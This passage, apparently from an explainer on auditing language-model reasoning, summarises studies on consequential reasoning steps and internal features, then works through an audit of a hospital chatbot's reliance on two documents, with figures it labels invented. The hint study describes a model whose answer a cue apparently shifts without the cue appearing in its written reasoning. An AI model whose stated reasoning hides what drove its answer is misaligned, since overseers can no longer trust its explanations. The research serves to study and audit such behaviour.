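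Du and colleagues then asked other language models to judge from the text alone which steps were consequential. They scored the rankings by average precision, where 1 is perfect. Because the measured importance is uncertain, even an ideal judge would score about 0.6. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that on problems like those in the training data. Judges trained on measured examples scored about 0.3 when the final answer was wrong but at most 0.10 when it was right. The experiment does not directly measure how well people would do, since all the judges were language models.

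Du and colleagues used the same method to study hints. They asked a small reasoning model to judge 100 moral disputes, with and without a cue suggesting one of the answers. Without the cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, but with the cue only 15% did. This drop is consistent with the cue influencing the answer without going through the reasoning, but does not prove it. If the model is certain to write a necessary step, the probability of the answer is already high before that step, so the step's measured importance is zero.

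Examining a model's internal features does not reliably identify what decided an answer either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. The overlap was generally high. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median fall only 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Some features with a large effect also matched nothing in the written reasoning. The researchers used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the results cannot show that the reasoning changed an answer.

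### A worked audit statement

Suppose a hospital's chatbot receives ten documents and a question about the maximum daily dose of a drug, and answers "40 mg". After rerunning the chatbot with random documents deleted, an auditor suspects that documents 3 and 8, which both state this dose, are responsible. The auditor tests this with new runs, because these documents may have stood out in the first runs by chance. The results below are invented.

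| Change to the prompt | Runs with the answer "40 mg" |
|---|---|
| None | 60 of 60 |
| Replace document 3 | 59 of 60 |
| Replace document 8 | 60 of 60 |
| Replace documents 3 and 8 | 2 of 60 |
| Delete documents 3 and 8 | 1 of 60 |
| Replace the other eight documents | 58 of 60 |
| Change the dose to 20 mg in documents 3 and 8 | 0 of 60 |

The auditor could then write:

> We tested one prompt on one fixed version of the chatbot, with 60 runs for each change. The answer "40 mg" depended on documents 3 and 8 as a pair. The chatbot gave this answer in all 60 runs with the full prompt, but in only 2 of 60 when we replaced both documents with texts of similar length about the same drug that state no dose. With 95% confidence, replacing the pair lowers the probability of this answer by at least 82 percentage points. Either document was enough when the other eight were present, since the chatbot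 still answered "40 mg" in 59 of 60 runs when we replaced only document 3 and in all 60 when we replaced only document 8. Deleting both documents had nearly the same effect as replacing them, so the result does not depend on our replacement texts. The chatbot did not need the other eight documents, since it gave the same answer in 58 of 60 runs without them. When we changed the dose in both documents to 20 mg, it answered "20 mg" in 58 of 60 runs, so it responded to the stated dose and not just to the presence of the documents. We do not know whether it drew on document 3, document 8 or both when it had the full prompt. We did not test whether its written reasoning carried the effect, and we make no claim about its internal mechanism. Our result applies to this question and these ten documents, and might not hold for others.
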